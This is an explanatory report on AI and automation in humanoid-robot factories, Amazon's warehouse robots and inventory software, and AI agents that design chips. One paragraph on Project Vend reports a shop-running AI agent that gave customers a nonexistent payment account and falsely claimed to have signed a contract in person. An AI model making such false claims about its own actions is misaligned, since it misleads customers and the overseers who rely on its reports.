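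XPENG, a Chinese electric-car maker, has begun automated production of its IRON humanoid. Electrical Technology's *China Builds First Factory Where Robots Build More Robots* (2026) presents the plant as the world's first of its kind, but the Munich factory makes that claim hard to accept unless the category is defined narrowly. How much of the robot's production is automated depends on who fits the hands and wiring and on who makes the motors, gears, batteries and chips. A plant that assembles bought-in parts has automated only the last stage of making a robot. The earlier stages include mines, foundries and chip factories, and a shortage of any one part would stop production.

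### Humanoids or purpose-built machines

Carmakers and ZhaoFeng's suppliers have argued for humanoid robots because they fit buildings sized for people. Supporters of purpose-built machines argue that these work several times faster and rarely fail, provided the owner arranges the building around them. *Humanoid robots won't be the future* (Dulianinov, 2026) backs specialised machines for factories.

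Whether a fixed arm or a humanoid is the better choice depends on how often the work changes. A fixed arm that loads a part every 10 seconds handles 360 an hour, while a humanoid like ZhaoFeng's, at about 37.5 seconds a part, handles 96. If the arm needs ten hours of refitting at each product change and the humanoid needs one, the arm still loads more parts over a week of continuous running unless the product changes 13 times or more. The cost of engineers and new fixtures at each change is a stronger argument for humanoids than lost hours, because a small supplier may be unable to afford it even once a month.

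Xiaomi uses humanoid robots in its Beijing car plant, and it says their success rate on some tasks rose from 90.2% in March 2026 to 98% in July (TechNode, *Xiaomi updates progress on humanoid robots in auto factory*, 2026). The robots later sorted parts for a full eight-hour shift (Maxam, *Xiaomi's humanoid robots complete a full 8-hour shift at its EV factory*, 2026). The plant finishes a car every 76 seconds. A robot that handled one part per car would handle about 380 in a shift, and at a 98% success rate it would fail seven or eight times. That is quite good for a new machine, but it means a person has to stay nearby.

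The failure rate fell about fivefold in four months. If that pace continued, the rate would be below one in a thousand by spring 2027. The improvement may well slow down, because the remaining failures are rarer and more varied, so the robots get fewer examples to learn from.

The car plant also doesn't fit well with the claim that humanoids are mainly for old buildings. It opened in 2024 with more than 700 conventional robots and 181 automated vehicles, and Xiaomi could have designed it without any jobs shaped for a person. Some jobs, such as sorting mixed parts, may still be cheaper to do with something like a human arm, even in a new plant. Or Xiaomi may want to sell humanoids and need a place to train and show them. The battery maker CATL has also begun to use humanoids on its lines, which gives the first explanation some support. But factories use few humanoids compared with ordinary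 automation. Agile Robots alone has put more than 20,000 automation systems into factories, and it hopes to ship thousands of units this year.

Both sides could be right for different kinds of owner. A company building a plant for millions of identical products has good reason to choose specialized machines, while a supplier with an old hall and frequent changes has reason to wait for better humanoids. The humanoids will have to get faster as well as more reliable, because at a quarter of the speed of a fixed arm they need cheap hardware and long running hours to compete.

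### What AI decided and what engineers decided

AI seems to have a narrower role at the Changping plant than in press accounts, which often describe an "AI brain" controlling it. When the weather changes how thick the glue is, software recalculates the pump pressure to keep the bond strong. This is an operating decision that needs no human approval. A system called iBrain handles the harder task of fitting the back cover, where the gap on each side must be no more than 0.05 millimetres. Engineers used to spend about four hours finding the right settings. The software now proposes them in two minutes, and the time to find and fix a fault on the line has fallen from two hours to three minutes, according to Jin (2026), in *Xiaomi показала завод будущего, который учится и становится умнее*, a Russian report of a presentation by Lei Jun.

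These figures also come from the company, and they concern the settings of existing machines. Engineers chose the 0.05-millimetre limit, designed the phone and the machine that fits the cover, and decided where the machine would stand. iF Design's *Xiaomi Hyper Intelligent Manufacturing Platform* (2026) reproduces Xiaomi's entry for a design award, which describes the platform as a visual management system with AI-driven early warnings. Its intended users are factory managers, production operators and other staff, so managers still decide how to respond to the warnings.

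At the Wuhan plant, cameras and AI models also inspect every key component, whereas older factories test samples by hand. Inspecting products is easier to hand over to AI than checking a new factory design, because the software processes thousands of examples a day and a mistake usually results in one bad part.

AI has more freedom in operating the humanoids than in operating the fixed machines. Xiaomi trained its model on 100,000 hours of data from real robots, and the model works out how to move when a part lies at an unexpected angle. But people decided which job the robot would do, where it would stand and what counted as success.

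Engineers made the mistakes at GM and Tesla, and no AI proposed those lines. Better software might have helped the Tesla robot hold a fibreglass mat, but it would not have removed the mat unless someone had allowed it to question the car's design and run the cabin noise test. An AI system that only sets pump pressures doesn't have that permission, however good it is. SlashGear points out that Xiaomi designs both its phones and the plant that makes them, so its engineers can change either without asking an outside manufacturer. That makes Changping a more likely place than most for AI to take on such design questions, but the reported uses of AI there all start from a phone and a production line that people have already designed.

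## Amazon's warehouses and stock decisions

In 2012 Amazon bought Kiva Systems, a Massachusetts company whose robots carried shelves around warehouses. Amazon now has more than a million robots in over 300 buildings, many of which it designed around them. It also uses machine-learning software to decide how much of each product to buy, a decision that depends on other companies as well as Amazon itself.

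### Shelves that travel to the worker

In a traditional warehouse, workers called pickers walk to fixed shelves to collect the items for each order. Del Rey (2024) reported in *Inside Amazon’s massive robot rollout* that pickers in Amazon's older buildings walked 10 to 20 miles a day. In Kiva's system, a flat robot drives under a portable shelving unit, called a pod, lifts it and takes it to a worker who stays at a workstation. *Coordinating Hundreds of Cooperative, Autonomous Vehicles in Warehouses*, an early description of the system, claims that it at least doubles output per worker.

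*Algorithm for Robotic Picking in Amazon Fulfillment Centers* (Allgor, Cezik and Chen, 2023) describes Amazon's version. Pods stand in a grid with workstations along its edge. After each trip the robot leaves the pod in any free cell, usually not the one it came from. Nobody has to walk among the shelves to find goods, so the storage area needs no aisles for people.

Allgor and colleagues, who work for Amazon, report that the robotic buildings hold 40% more stock and that Amazon needs about 29% less storage space. The two figures almost certainly describe the same gain, since fitting 1.4 times as much into each square metre cuts the space for a given stock to 1/1.4, or 71%. The gain is modest partly because robots need lanes too, and partly because a person must still reach every shelf of the pod, which limits its height.

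The robots did not achieve their full savings with Kiva's original software, which planned one order at a time. At Amazon, different workers pick the items of one order from different pods, and the items are then combined at a wall of small shelves, one for each order. In 2015 Amazon's researchers rewrote the software to take more items from a pod each time a robot fetched it. Taking five items instead of two on a 60-metre trip cuts the robot's travel per item from 30 metres to 12.

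The new software plans tens of minutes of picking, carries out the first minute, then plans again with the latest orders. It has to meet each order's deadline, keep every picker busy and keep half-finished orders from filling the wall, which would hold up picking. The software cut the distance robots travel per item by 62% and the number of robots needed by 31%, which saved Amazon about half a billion dollars. The number of robots fell by less than the distance, probably because robots also carry pods for restocking and wait at the workstations. Amazon made robotic centres its standard only after this change.

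The redesign removed the walking but made the remaining work more repetitive. According to Del Rey, Amazon expected workers to pick more items an hour once they stood still, and repeated movements can cause strains. Amazon says injuries in 2023 were 8.5% lower at its robotic sites than at the others. An investigative publication found the opposite in 2020, but Amazon disputed the finding.

### Shreveport and later sites

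Amazon opened its most automated warehouse in Shreveport, Louisiana, in late 2024. It has five floors and more than 3 million square feet, and Amazon says it has robots in every main production area. A storage system called Sequoia holds over 30 million items in containers. Mobile robots and robot arms bring the containers to workstations, where people store and pick items between mid-thigh and mid-chest height. An arm called Sparrow gathers items into totes, and other machines help pack orders.

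Robin arms then sort the packages. Cardinal, another arm, lifts packages of up to 50 pounds by suction, reads their labels and stacks them in the cart for the right truck, according to FreightWaves' *Robots drive $10B Amazon investment for European fulfillment centers*. A mobile robot called Proteus, which can move among people, takes the carts to the loading dock. Amazon keeps heavier robots such as Titan on a restricted floor. At Mt. Juliet, Tennessee, the slightly older site that Del Rey visited, people loaded the trucks.

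People also go onto the robot floor when something goes wrong. Stinson (2019), in *Floor Health Predictive Support for Highly Automated Distribution Centers*, found that fallen products, spills and broken-down robots block routes, causing detours that add to congestion. According to Amazon, workers there can wear vests with Wi-Fi transmitters so that the robots can locate them. The vests would be unnecessary if no one entered the floor.

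Amazon's public statements about the new sites differ in emphasis from internal documents that the New York Times obtained in 2025. The documents' figures in the table come from Fortune's *Amazon just might replace 500,000 humans with robots* (2025) and Outlook Business.

| Subject | Amazon in public | Internal documents |
|---|---|---|
| Staff at Shreveport | 2,500 when fully running, with 30% more maintenance and engineering jobs | about 25% fewer workers than without the automation |
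| Cost | aims to cut the cost of serving customers by 25% in peak seasons | 30 cents saved per item, up to $12.6 billion over 2025–2027 |
| Speed | processing times up to 25% shorter | no figure reported |
| Hiring | total headcount will keep growing | 160,000 US hires avoided by 2027, over 600,000 by 2033 |

Both accounts can be true, because a company that sells more can avoid hiring and still grow. The documents describe a goal of copying the Shreveport design at about 40 sites, but that alone would not avoid 160,000 hires. If 2,500 workers are 75% of what a conventional site would need, Shreveport needs about 830 fewer workers, and 40 such sites would need about 33,000 fewer. The rest of the reduction would have to come from robots in existing buildings or from much deeper automation than Shreveport's. Amazon says it designed the new machines to fit existing buildings as well.

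Tye Brady, chief technologist at Amazon Robotics, told Del Rey that an empty, lights-out warehouse was "not even close" to his goal. When Del Rey's group arrived at Mt. Juliet, one of the robot systems was down and staff were repairing it. Later he saw a worker use a joystick to move a malfunctioning robot. Fortune (2025) asked an interviewee whether a highly automated warehouse would need fewer than a thousand people. He said no, because more robots would process more orders and so produce more errors for people to resolve.

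Amazon unveiled Blue Jay, a system that coordinates several robot arms, in October 2025. Four months later, Amazon was no longer using it in its operations, according to a note added to *Introducing Blue Jay and Project Eluna* (Greenawalt, 2025). Even a successful robot can take years to spread. Proteus dates from 2022 and works at 25 US centres, according to FashionUnited's *Amazon unveils new AI warehouse robots*.

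Newer sites still rely on the method Amazon bought in 2012. *Behind the scenes of Amazon's automated Washington warehouse* (Stroh, 2026) describes a tour of a centre in Kent where Hercules, the current shelf-carrying robot, works alongside packing machines. Amazon is also putting €10 billion into its European network, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Amazon unveils new AI warehouse robot in US$12 billion Europe push* (2026). The plan includes wider use of Vulcan, a robot with a sense of touch that handles the top and bottom rows of the pods. If robots handled every row, pods could be taller than a person can reach.

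A four-storey centre planned for Brisbane in 2028 is designed to process 125 million packages a year and employ more than 1,000 people. That is at most 125,000 packages a year per job, or about one per minute worked.

### How the fleet finds its way

Computers in the cloud plan each robot's path along virtual streets with fixed directions of travel, according to Amazon Science's *Watch Amazon's mobile robots in action*. The planner described in Amazon Science's *Predicting congestion in fleets of robots* routed each robot separately and ignored how the robots affected one another, so a short route for one robot could add to a jam that delayed many others.

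Amazon's engineers wanted to predict such jams. They know the rules the robots follow and could in principle simulate the traffic, but simulating a couple of thousand robots faster than real time takes too much computing, according to Amazon Science's *Amazon builds first foundation model for multirobot coordination*. Planning the fleet's movements already uses all the available computing time. A model trained on past traffic can estimate the outcome much more quickly.

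Amazon Robotics describes four such models in *DeepFleet* (2025). They were trained on records of robots in Amazon's warehouses, including each robot's position, heading, destination and load. The robot-centric model predicts one robot's next action, such as moving forward, turning, waiting or lifting a pod, from the 30 nearest robots, 100 nearest floor markers and 100 nearest objects. The robot-floor model adds a view of the whole floor. The image-floor model treats the floor as a picture with one pixel for each location, and the graph-floor model treats it as a network of connected points.

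The researchers tested the models on seven days of traffic from seven floors that they had kept out of the training data. Each model predicted the next 60 seconds of movement. The position error is the average distance between the predicted and actual paths after aligning them in time. The congestion error is the error in the model's prediction of the share of travel time that robots lose because of other robots.

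| Model | Size (million parameters) | Training data (robot-hours) | Position error (metres) | Congestion error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot-centric | 97 | 5 million | 8.7 | 3.4% |
| Robot-floor | 840 | 0.7 million | 16.1 | 9.6% |
| Image-floor | 900 | 3 million | 25.0 | 187% |
| Graph-floor | 13 | 2 million | 10.8 | 14.2% |

If robots lost 20% of their travel time to congestion, the robot-centric model's estimate would typically be off by about 0.7 percentage points. That is accurate enough to be useful, even though the model's predicted paths are off by nearly nine metres. The comparison between the models is less reliable, because they differed in size and in the amount of training data. The amounts of data were also small for Amazon, whose million robots would produce 5 million robot-hours in five hours of work.

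The evidence that DeepFleet saves travel time is weaker. Amazon announced in June 2025 that the model would improve the fleet's travel time by 10%. Amazon Science later wrote that DeepFleet could already help assign tasks and route robots, with a 10% gain in efficiency. But the same article ends by describing congestion prediction as the initial use and task assignment as a longer-term goal. The DeepFleet paper measures only predictions and gives no figure for travel time. Without a published comparison, the 10% is best treated as a company estimate.

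The models also do not look for better routes by themselves, because they are trained to reproduce the movements that Amazon's existing planner produced. They only forecast traffic, so another program or an engineer has to propose alternative plans and use the forecasts to choose between them. The researchers list forecasting congestion, changing routes and rescheduling as uses, none of which involves changing the building's layout.

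### How much stock to buy

Amazon has to buy an item before a robot can fetch it. Suppose a shop sells kettles at a profit of $10 each, and weekly demand is equally likely to be 80, 100 or 120. Every Monday the shop orders enough to bring its stock up to a chosen level. Each kettle left over at the end of the week costs $2 in storage and tied-up money. With fresh food, each leftover might cost $12 because the shop would have to throw it away.

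| Stock on Monday | Average sales | Average left over | Weekly profit at $2 per leftover | Weekly profit at $12 per leftover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 80 | 0 | $800 | $800 |
| 100 | 93.3 | 6.7 | $920 | $853 |
| 120 | 100 | 20 | $960 | $760 |

The shop should hold 120 kettles but 100 units of the fresh food. With a perfect forecast, it would earn $1,000 a week from kettles, $40 more than with the best fixed rule. Better software can therefore add only a little profit per product, though this may add up to a lot for a company with millions of products.

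Real ordering is harder because delivery times are unpredictable, demand in one week is related to demand in the next, and prices change to match competitors'. In *Deep Inventory Management* (2022), Madeka, Torkkola and colleagues, most of whom worked at Amazon, trained a neural network to place orders under these conditions. They built a simulator from historical data to replay past weeks and calculate the results of orders that Amazon had not placed. This method works if the size of the company's orders has little effect on what customers want. It is weakest where stock ran out, because sales records do not count customers who found nothing to buy.

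The simulator is also differentiable, so a computer can calculate how a slightly larger order in one week would have changed profit in every later week. The training method, Direct Backprop, uses this calculation to adjust the network directly, whereas much reinforcement learning has to try many actions and see which do well. Madeka and colleagues report that it beat standard methods in simulation and in real deployments. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Inventory Networks* (2023) points out that the comparison was with Amazon's internal methods, and its own code is public so that others can reproduce its results.

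*Learning an Inventory Control Policy with General Inventory Arrival Dynamics* (2023) gives detailed field results from "a large e-retailer", presumably Amazon, since the trials used Direct Backprop. Each trial lasted several months, covered thousands of products and compared the learned policy with the retailer's existing one. The first trial used a policy trained on delivery times alone, and the other two used one trained on a fuller model of how goods arrive.

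| Change against the existing policy | Trial 1 | Trial 2 | Trial 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock held | −15.2% | +11.1% | +3.3% |
| Quantity ordered | +31.1% | −7.2% | no clear change |
| Sales | no clear change | +3.4% | +1.8% |
| Reward (the objective it was trained on) | no clear change | +3.5% | +2.7% |

The first trial cut stock by 15%, but only the later trials clearly improved the objective, and they did so by holding more stock and selling more. In the first trial, the policy ordered 31% more, yet stock fell and sales did not clearly change. If the extra goods had arrived, stock or sales would have risen, so suppliers most likely delivered part of the orders late or not at all.

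The newest results come from the Chinese retailer Alibaba. *DeepStock* (2026) compares its learned policy in April 2025 with a calculation of what the previous algorithm would have ordered. Stock turned over one day faster for international products and two days faster for domestic ones, with no noticeable difference in how often products ran out. Alibaba estimates that, on an average stock worth 5 billion yuan, this would free 350 million yuan and save about 13.3 million yuan (less than $2 million) a year in capital costs. Turnover time also fell by 20% during 2025, but there was no control group, so other changes may have contributed.

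### AI agents and outside suppliers

The stock policies set order quantities, but people define the objective, select the training data and decide when to retrain. Agents built on language models could in principle carry out more of these steps, because they can read contracts and write to suppliers.

Amazon's own agents, Project Eluna and a new version of Proteus, have a narrower role and do not buy anything. Eluna, which Greenawalt describes, makes recommendations to warehouse operators, who make the decisions. The new Proteus will take conversational instructions and work out its own priorities, route and timing. In June 2026, Amazon was still testing it in its laboratories and planned to deploy it in Europe in the first half of 2027.

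In 2025, a small experiment called Project Vend gave an agent more authority. Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, let the model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The agent found suppliers, chose the stock and set prices. It sold metal cubes below cost, let customers talk it into discounts, told some of them to pay into an account that did not exist and claimed to have signed a contract in person. Newer models did better in a later phase, so the losses are weak evidence of what current agents can do. But the false claim about the contract shows why a company might let an agent propose a purchase long before letting it sign for one.

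Suppliers' delivery times would limit even a much better agent. In the kettle example, the shop needs spare stock because it doesn't know how many kettles it will sell before the next delivery. If deliveries took four weeks instead of one, and each week's demand were independent, that uncertainty would double rather than quadruple, because the ups and downs of different weeks partly cancel. The shop would then need roughly twice the spare stock. It would need a faster supplier to avoid this extra stock, because better ordering cannot remove the uncertainty.

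Contracts also fix many terms before the software places an order, including the price, the minimum order and the penalty for late delivery. Changing them requires the supplier's consent. A retailer can correct a mistaken weekly order the following week, but a bad annual contract binds it for a year, so managers have more reason to keep approving contracts themselves.

Data on suppliers are also scarce. A retailer has records of millions of sales, but it may negotiate with a given supplier only once a year. Developers can replay past demand because customers would have wanted the same kettles whatever the retailer ordered, but they cannot replay a negotiation because the supplier's answer depends on the offer. An agent could learn faster if suppliers shared their costs, spare capacity and production schedules, but sharing these would weaken the suppliers' position in the next price negotiation.

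## Computer chips designed by AI

AI agents have gone further in chip design than in factories or warehouses. Since December 2025, several have turned a written specification into a complete layout, the drawing a factory uses to make a chip, without human help. None of their developers has yet reported making a chip from one of these layouts.

### From specification to factory

A chip project starts with a specification, which sets out what the chip must do, how fast and with how much power. Engineers then write the logic description, code that defines what each part of the chip does on every tick of its clock. A program converts this code into a list of connected gates, small circuits that each perform one simple operation. Other programs work out where the gates go on the chip and how the wires between them run.

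The engineers check that the logic is correct, that signals arrive within one tick of the chip's clock and that the layout meets the factory's rules. They then send the layout to the factory, a step called tape-out. The factory makes masks, the stencils used to print each layer of the circuit onto silicon.

Krishna, Krishna and Chin (2026) estimate in *Design Conductor* that a leading-edge chip costs well over $400 million. They work for Verkor, a startup that builds a chip-design agent, so they have an interest in making the usual process look expensive. The table combines their estimates with figures from a Siemens EDA survey, the *2026 Functional Verification Study*, and from Tom's Hardware's *The state of agentic AI in chip design tools in 2026*. Separate figures for the specification are hard to find.

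| Step | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Logic description, with its first checks | four to six months for a team | mostly salaries |
| Placement and wiring | days to weeks for some single runs of the tools | salaries, software and servers |
| Checking, throughout the project | about half of project time | often over half of spending |
| Masks and manufacture | several months | over $30 million for one set of masks at 2 nanometres, the newest generation |
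| Whole chip | 18 to 36 months | over $400 million |

### Placement as a game

A section of a large chip may contain hundreds of big blocks, mostly memory, and millions of gates. Floorplanning means deciding where the big blocks go. A poor floorplan requires longer wires, which slow the chip and waste power.

Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues at Google (2021), in *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design*, treated floorplanning as a game for one player. The board is the empty chip, divided into a grid. On each turn a neural network puts one block on a free square. After the last block, a conventional program fills in the gates and the network receives a score:

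R = −(W + λC + γD)

W is the estimated total wire length, C is congestion (how many wires need to run through the same space) and D is density (how tightly the parts are packed). The weights λ and γ set how much C and D count. The network gets a reward only at the end of each game, so it has to learn from many complete games which early moves tend to lead to good scores. This kind of training is called reinforcement learning.

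The method estimates a wire's length by drawing the smallest rectangle around the blocks that the wire joins and adding the rectangle's width and height. For blocks at (0,0), (3,1) and (1,4), the rectangle is 3 wide and 4 high, so the estimate is 7. Moving the third block to (1,2) cuts it to 5. The method uses estimates because the network needs thousands of games and a full run of the wiring tools can take hours or days. A floorplan that scores well may therefore turn out badly once the tools have wired it.

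The network practised on blocks from earlier Google chips. Google's researchers reported that it could then produce floorplans for new blocks in under six hours, and that these matched or beat those made by the company's engineers on power, speed and area. Google used some of the network's floorplans in its next AI processor, or TPU.

### The dispute over Google's results

Google later published code but not the TPU designs behind its main comparison, so other researchers had to rebuild the experiment. Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023), in *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, compared the method with simulated annealing, a technique from the 1980s. Simulated annealing moves blocks at random and keeps every improvement. It also accepts some changes that make the layout worse, but fewer over time, to avoid getting stuck in a mediocre arrangement.

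In the group's first tests, annealing usually matched or beat Google's method. The group also found that Google's code started from a rough placement made by a commercial tool, which the 2021 paper had not explained, and that a better score in the game often did not mean a better finished chip.

Igor Markov, a chip-design researcher, argued in *The False Dawn* (2023) that the 2021 paper left out too much for anyone to verify it. He concluded, based on Cheng's tests and a separate evaluation by researchers inside Google, that the method was slower than commercial software and gave worse results than annealing or human designers.

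Google replied in 2024 with an addendum in *Nature*, which had published the original paper, and with *That Chip Has Sailed*, by Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean. They said Cheng's group had not first trained the system on earlier blocks, had used far less computing power, had stopped training too early and had tested on older kinds of chip. They also said the rough starting placement did not affect the results, and noted that Markov worked for Synopsys, which sells competing software.

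Cheng and colleagues have since revised their paper to address several of these objections. They tested AlphaChip, the newer version of Google's method, both from scratch and with further training, added 7-nanometre designs and strengthened their annealing program. They still consider it unconfirmed that the practice stage helps or that the method can handle larger designs.

The method is clearly good enough for Google to use. Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* reports that the method has done more of the floorplan in each new TPU generation, with shorter wires than the company's own engineers achieved. But a chip with a slightly worse floorplan would also work, so Google's use of the method does not show that it is the best available. Nobody outside Google can repeat the comparison on TPU blocks. It remains unclear whether the method beats a well-tuned annealing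 program given the same computing time.

### A smaller change to a Google chip

AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind agent, rewrites code, tests each version and builds on the best ones. In 2025 Google reported that the agent had edited the logic description of an arithmetic circuit for a future TPU to remove unnecessary bits. Google's engineers checked that the circuit still gave the right answers before accepting the change. In its paper on the agent, Google added that conventional software later in the design process had found the same saving, so the edit mattered more as a test of the agent than as an improvement to the chip.

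According to Google DeepMind (2026), Google's chief scientist Jeff Dean later described an AlphaEvolve circuit as "so counterintuitive yet efficient" that it went into the silicon of the next TPUs. If he meant the same circuit, the description is generous. Google has not given the circuit's size or speed.

### Agents that produce a whole layout

*ASIC-Agent* (2025) divided the work among several agents, including one to check the logic and another to run open-source layout tools. Verkor's Design Conductor then produced a complete processor from a 219-word document specifying a simple design with a target speed of 1.6 GHz, or 1.6 billion clock cycles a second. It also had access to Spike, a trusted simulator of the processor's instruction set.

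The agent wrote a design and compared its behaviour with Spike's, step by step. In one case it traced a wrong result to an instruction that the processor should have cancelled after a jump. It produced layouts for several variants, and after 12 hours the best ran at 1.48 GHz in simulation. Krishna and colleagues compare its performance to that of an Intel Celeron from 2011. The layouts follow ASAP7, a set of rules that universities created for research. The rules describe an imaginary 7-nanometre process, so no factory could make the layouts as drawn.

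Some engineers objected that similar processor designs were probably in the model's training data. Krishna and colleagues call this objection specious, but their next project, described in *Design Conductor 2.0* (2026), is a better answer. They asked the agent for an accelerator built around TurboQuant, a method published by Google for shrinking a language model's working memory, and knew of no existing hardware for it. The agent worked for 80 hours from a one-page brief, the research papers and an existing software version. It fitted the design to a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip that engineers can reconfigure to imitate other chips, but the tests with a language model ran in simulation.

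The largest of these designs to pass every layout check is a processor with its own memory, timer and connections to other devices, built by the agent in *ChipOmni* (Wang, Mao and colleagues, 2026). The agent fixed 12 recorded problems without help, and the layout tools it ran cut the wiring faults from 82,385 to zero in seven rounds. The task required a speed of only 25 MHz, which allows 40 nanoseconds per clock cycle. The slowest signal had almost 24 nanoseconds to spare, which suggests that the chip could run at about 60 MHz.

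Architect Labs, a startup in California, reports two designs. Redwood is an AI accelerator that its system built in under two weeks. On an FPGA, it produced 12.1 tokens (word fragments) a second, against 28 for a small Nvidia computer, according to *ИИ сам спроектировал чип для ИИ* (2026), a Russian news report. The company forecasts that a future 8-nanometre chip will be 1.75 times as fast as the Nvidia computer. Frostbite, the other design, is a processor with a new instruction set. Tom's Hardware's *AI agents design an entirely new CPU architecture from scratch, startup claims* reports that Frostbite did 4.59 times as much work per watt as a conventional processor that the company says it cannot name. On the 15 programs that the agents had not used for tuning, the figure was 3.83.

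The last row of the table, included for contrast, is Jalapeño, an AI processor from OpenAI and the chipmaker Broadcom. OpenAI says the chip went from design to production in nine months with the help of OpenAI's own models. According to *Jalapeño is the first AI chip from OpenAI and Broadcom* (Washenko, 2026), the models helped with parts of the design and optimisation, alongside Broadcom's engineers.

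| Design | Size | Human help | Clock speed | Made or simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design Conductor's processor | 0.0028 mm², without cache memory | 219-word requirements, reference simulator | 1.48 GHz | simulated |
| Design Conductor 2.0's accelerator | 5,129 arithmetic units, about 5.7 mm² if made at 16 nanometres | one-page brief, papers, existing software | 125 MHz | fitted to an FPGA, tested in simulation |
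| ChipOmni's processor system | 224,181 cells (gates and similar small circuits), 5.42 mm² | written specification | 25 MHz | simulated |
| Redwood | not published | specification by two architects | 250 MHz | running on an FPGA |
| Frostbite | 16 processing tiles | staff chose the programs it should run well | 500 MHz | simulated |
| Jalapeño | 64 core slices, 700 watts | engineers at OpenAI and Broadcom | 1.70 GHz | manufactured |

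The Jalapeño speed comes from chips already running in OpenAI's laboratories, according to Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026*. Jalapeño is the only chip in the table that has been manufactured, and people did more of the work on it than on any of the others.

### Radio circuits that people cannot readily interpret

Engineers can read the code that these agents write, but the shapes that Karahan and colleagues at Princeton generated for radio chips are much harder to follow. Their 2024 paper in *Nature Communications* covers the metal patterns that guide very high-frequency signals between transistors. Engineers usually start from a familiar pattern, such as a coil or a straight line, and adjust its dimensions.

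The Princeton group used inverse design, starting from the behaviour they wanted and searching for a pattern that produced it. They divided the area into small squares, each either metal or empty. Even a grid of 16 by 16 squares allows about 10^77 patterns, and running a full electromagnetic simulation of each would be far too slow, so they trained a neural network on simulated examples to predict how any pattern would behave. A search program then changes squares until the predicted behaviour matches the target, which takes minutes.

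The results look like random blotches, and no part has an obvious function. The group had amplifiers made with such patterns and measured them, which is evidence that they work even if nobody understands how. Understanding matters more when something goes wrong. An engineer who finds that a coil resonates at too low a frequency knows to make it smaller, but has no such rule for a blotch and has to run the search again. If the error is in the network that predicts the patterns, the search will repeat it. Kaushik Sengupta, who led the work, has said that people still need to correct the tool's errors.

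In a milder example, Frostbite's idle tiles take spare work from neighbouring tiles, a behaviour the company says no person specified. Engineers could recognise it afterwards because it is a well-known technique called work stealing.

### Why most faults can be found in software

A digital chip is much more predictable than a rocket engine, which has to be fired before anyone knows whether it works. The chip's circuits treat every voltage as either 0 or 1, so small disturbances disappear at the next gate. If signals arrive on time, a simulation of the logic shows what the real chip will do. An agent can therefore change a design, run the tests and read the result without a physical chip. In *LLM Agent-Based Design of RISC-V CPUs with FPGA-in-the-Loop Evaluation* (2026), the agents ran 115 logic simulations and fitted 40 designs to an FPGA, but needed only four runs on the physical board.

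Simulation covers only the cases that someone tries. Design Conductor 2.0 tested a circuit that adds two 32-bit numbers with 918,000 examples, about one in 20 trillion of the 2^64 possible input pairs. Testing every pair would take 585 years at a billion tests a second. Engineers therefore deliberately choose awkward cases, and for some properties they use formal proof, in which software shows mathematically that a statement holds for every input.

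A proof establishes only the statement it proves, and agents are still poor at writing these statements. ChipOmni wrote statements for 83 real designs, for example that a circuit always answers a request within a few clock cycles. The proof software confirmed 58% of them and found counterexamples to a third. When the researchers deliberately added faults to the designs, the statements caught 18% of the faults, compared with 10% for the underlying model working alone. Simulation would catch many of the faults that the statements missed.

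Checking is also the agents' biggest expense. In Verkor's projects, most of the money spent on the model went to verification and to getting signals to arrive in time. Because of a lack of servers, the agent could test the TurboQuant accelerator only on a 64-token text, while real use might involve 32,000 tokens. Krishna and colleagues identify human review as the main bottleneck.

The software company Cadence says its agents cut a five-week round of checking to less than a day, more than 40 times faster. Tom's Hardware notes that all such speedup figures come from the vendors or their customers. If checking takes half of a project and becomes 40 times faster, the project still takes 51% as long as before. Placement and wiring would then take up most of the remaining time, and an agent may wait days for one result in those steps.

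Chips have meanwhile become harder to get right. The share of projects whose first manufactured version was good enough for production fell from about 32% in 2020 to 24% in 2022, according to Flaherty's *Astonishing and shocking drop in first silicon success*. Siemens EDA puts it at 14.4% in 2024 and 5% in 2026. The survey changed how it recruited participants after 2022, which may explain part of the fall between 2022 and 2024 but does not affect the latest fall. Siemens sells checking software, so it has a reason to publicise the problem, but its chief verification scientist says the data do not establish a cause and points to a wider range of faults, including firmware, security and power.

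### Where software checks stop working

A specification can leave out a requirement that its writers took for granted. Verkor's 219-word specification limited how many clock cycles the processor could spend per instruction. Without that limit, the agent sometimes built a processor that handled jumps much more slowly, and its tests would not have detected the problem.

Architect Labs' agents first planned Frostbite in a 141-page document, which the company deleted after the first logic description because many of the numbers were physically impossible. The agents then wrote the specification in a formal language that a proof checker can read. This prevents contradictions and vague wording, but the checker cannot detect requirements that the customer forgot to state. Wang and colleagues likewise say that their agent remains untested on requirements that are hard to turn into checks.

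Analogue circuits, such as radio amplifiers and sensor inputs, respond to the exact voltage. Heat, interference from nearby wires and small differences between supposedly identical transistors change their output. ChipOmni solved each of the 30 tasks in an analogue design test at least once, but the test simulated circuit diagrams without a physical layout or manufacturing variations. Digital chips have analogue parts too, including the circuits that generate the clock signal and those that send data off the chip.

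The price of a failed manufacturing run also keeps people involved. In an invented example, an expert review costs $2 million and lowers the chance of a failed run from 50% to 40%. If a failure costs $30 million in new masks, the review saves $3 million on average, more than it costs. On an old process where a run costs $100,000, the same review would save only $10,000. Owners are therefore likely to accept unreviewed designs first on old, cheap processes. ChipOmni's chip probably uses such a process, since its layout software was first built for a 130-nanometre one.

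Companies that sell design agents still leave approval to people. *Synopsys debuts Autopilot platform for developing chips autonomously using AI* (Downing, 2026) reports that Synopsys plans to make its platform of seven specialised agents generally available by the end of 2026. A Synopsys executive told Tom's Hardware that people would keep the crucial approvals. *Silicon is starting to design silicon* (Shilov, 2026) found that people also still define the architecture and make the fundamental decisions. In the experiment with the FPGA board, a person set the goals, suggested the main directions, approved the work and decided when to stop.

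## Rocket engines and car frames generated by software

Engineers have built and tested rocket engines and car frames whose shapes came from software, while chips designed by AI agents have yet to reach a factory. A metal part is harder to check on a computer than a digital chip because it also has to survive heat, vibration and years of use.

### Three ways to generate a shape

*Evolutionary search* imitates natural selection. The program starts with random designs, simulates and scores each one, discards the worst, and alters or combines the rest to make new designs. It repeats this cycle for many generations. NASA researchers used evolutionary search to design an antenna for Space Technology 5, a mission of three small satellites that flew in 2006. The resulting antenna was a few centimetres of irregularly bent wire. When planners changed the satellites' orbit, the researchers changed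 how the program scored designs and had a new antenna in about a month.

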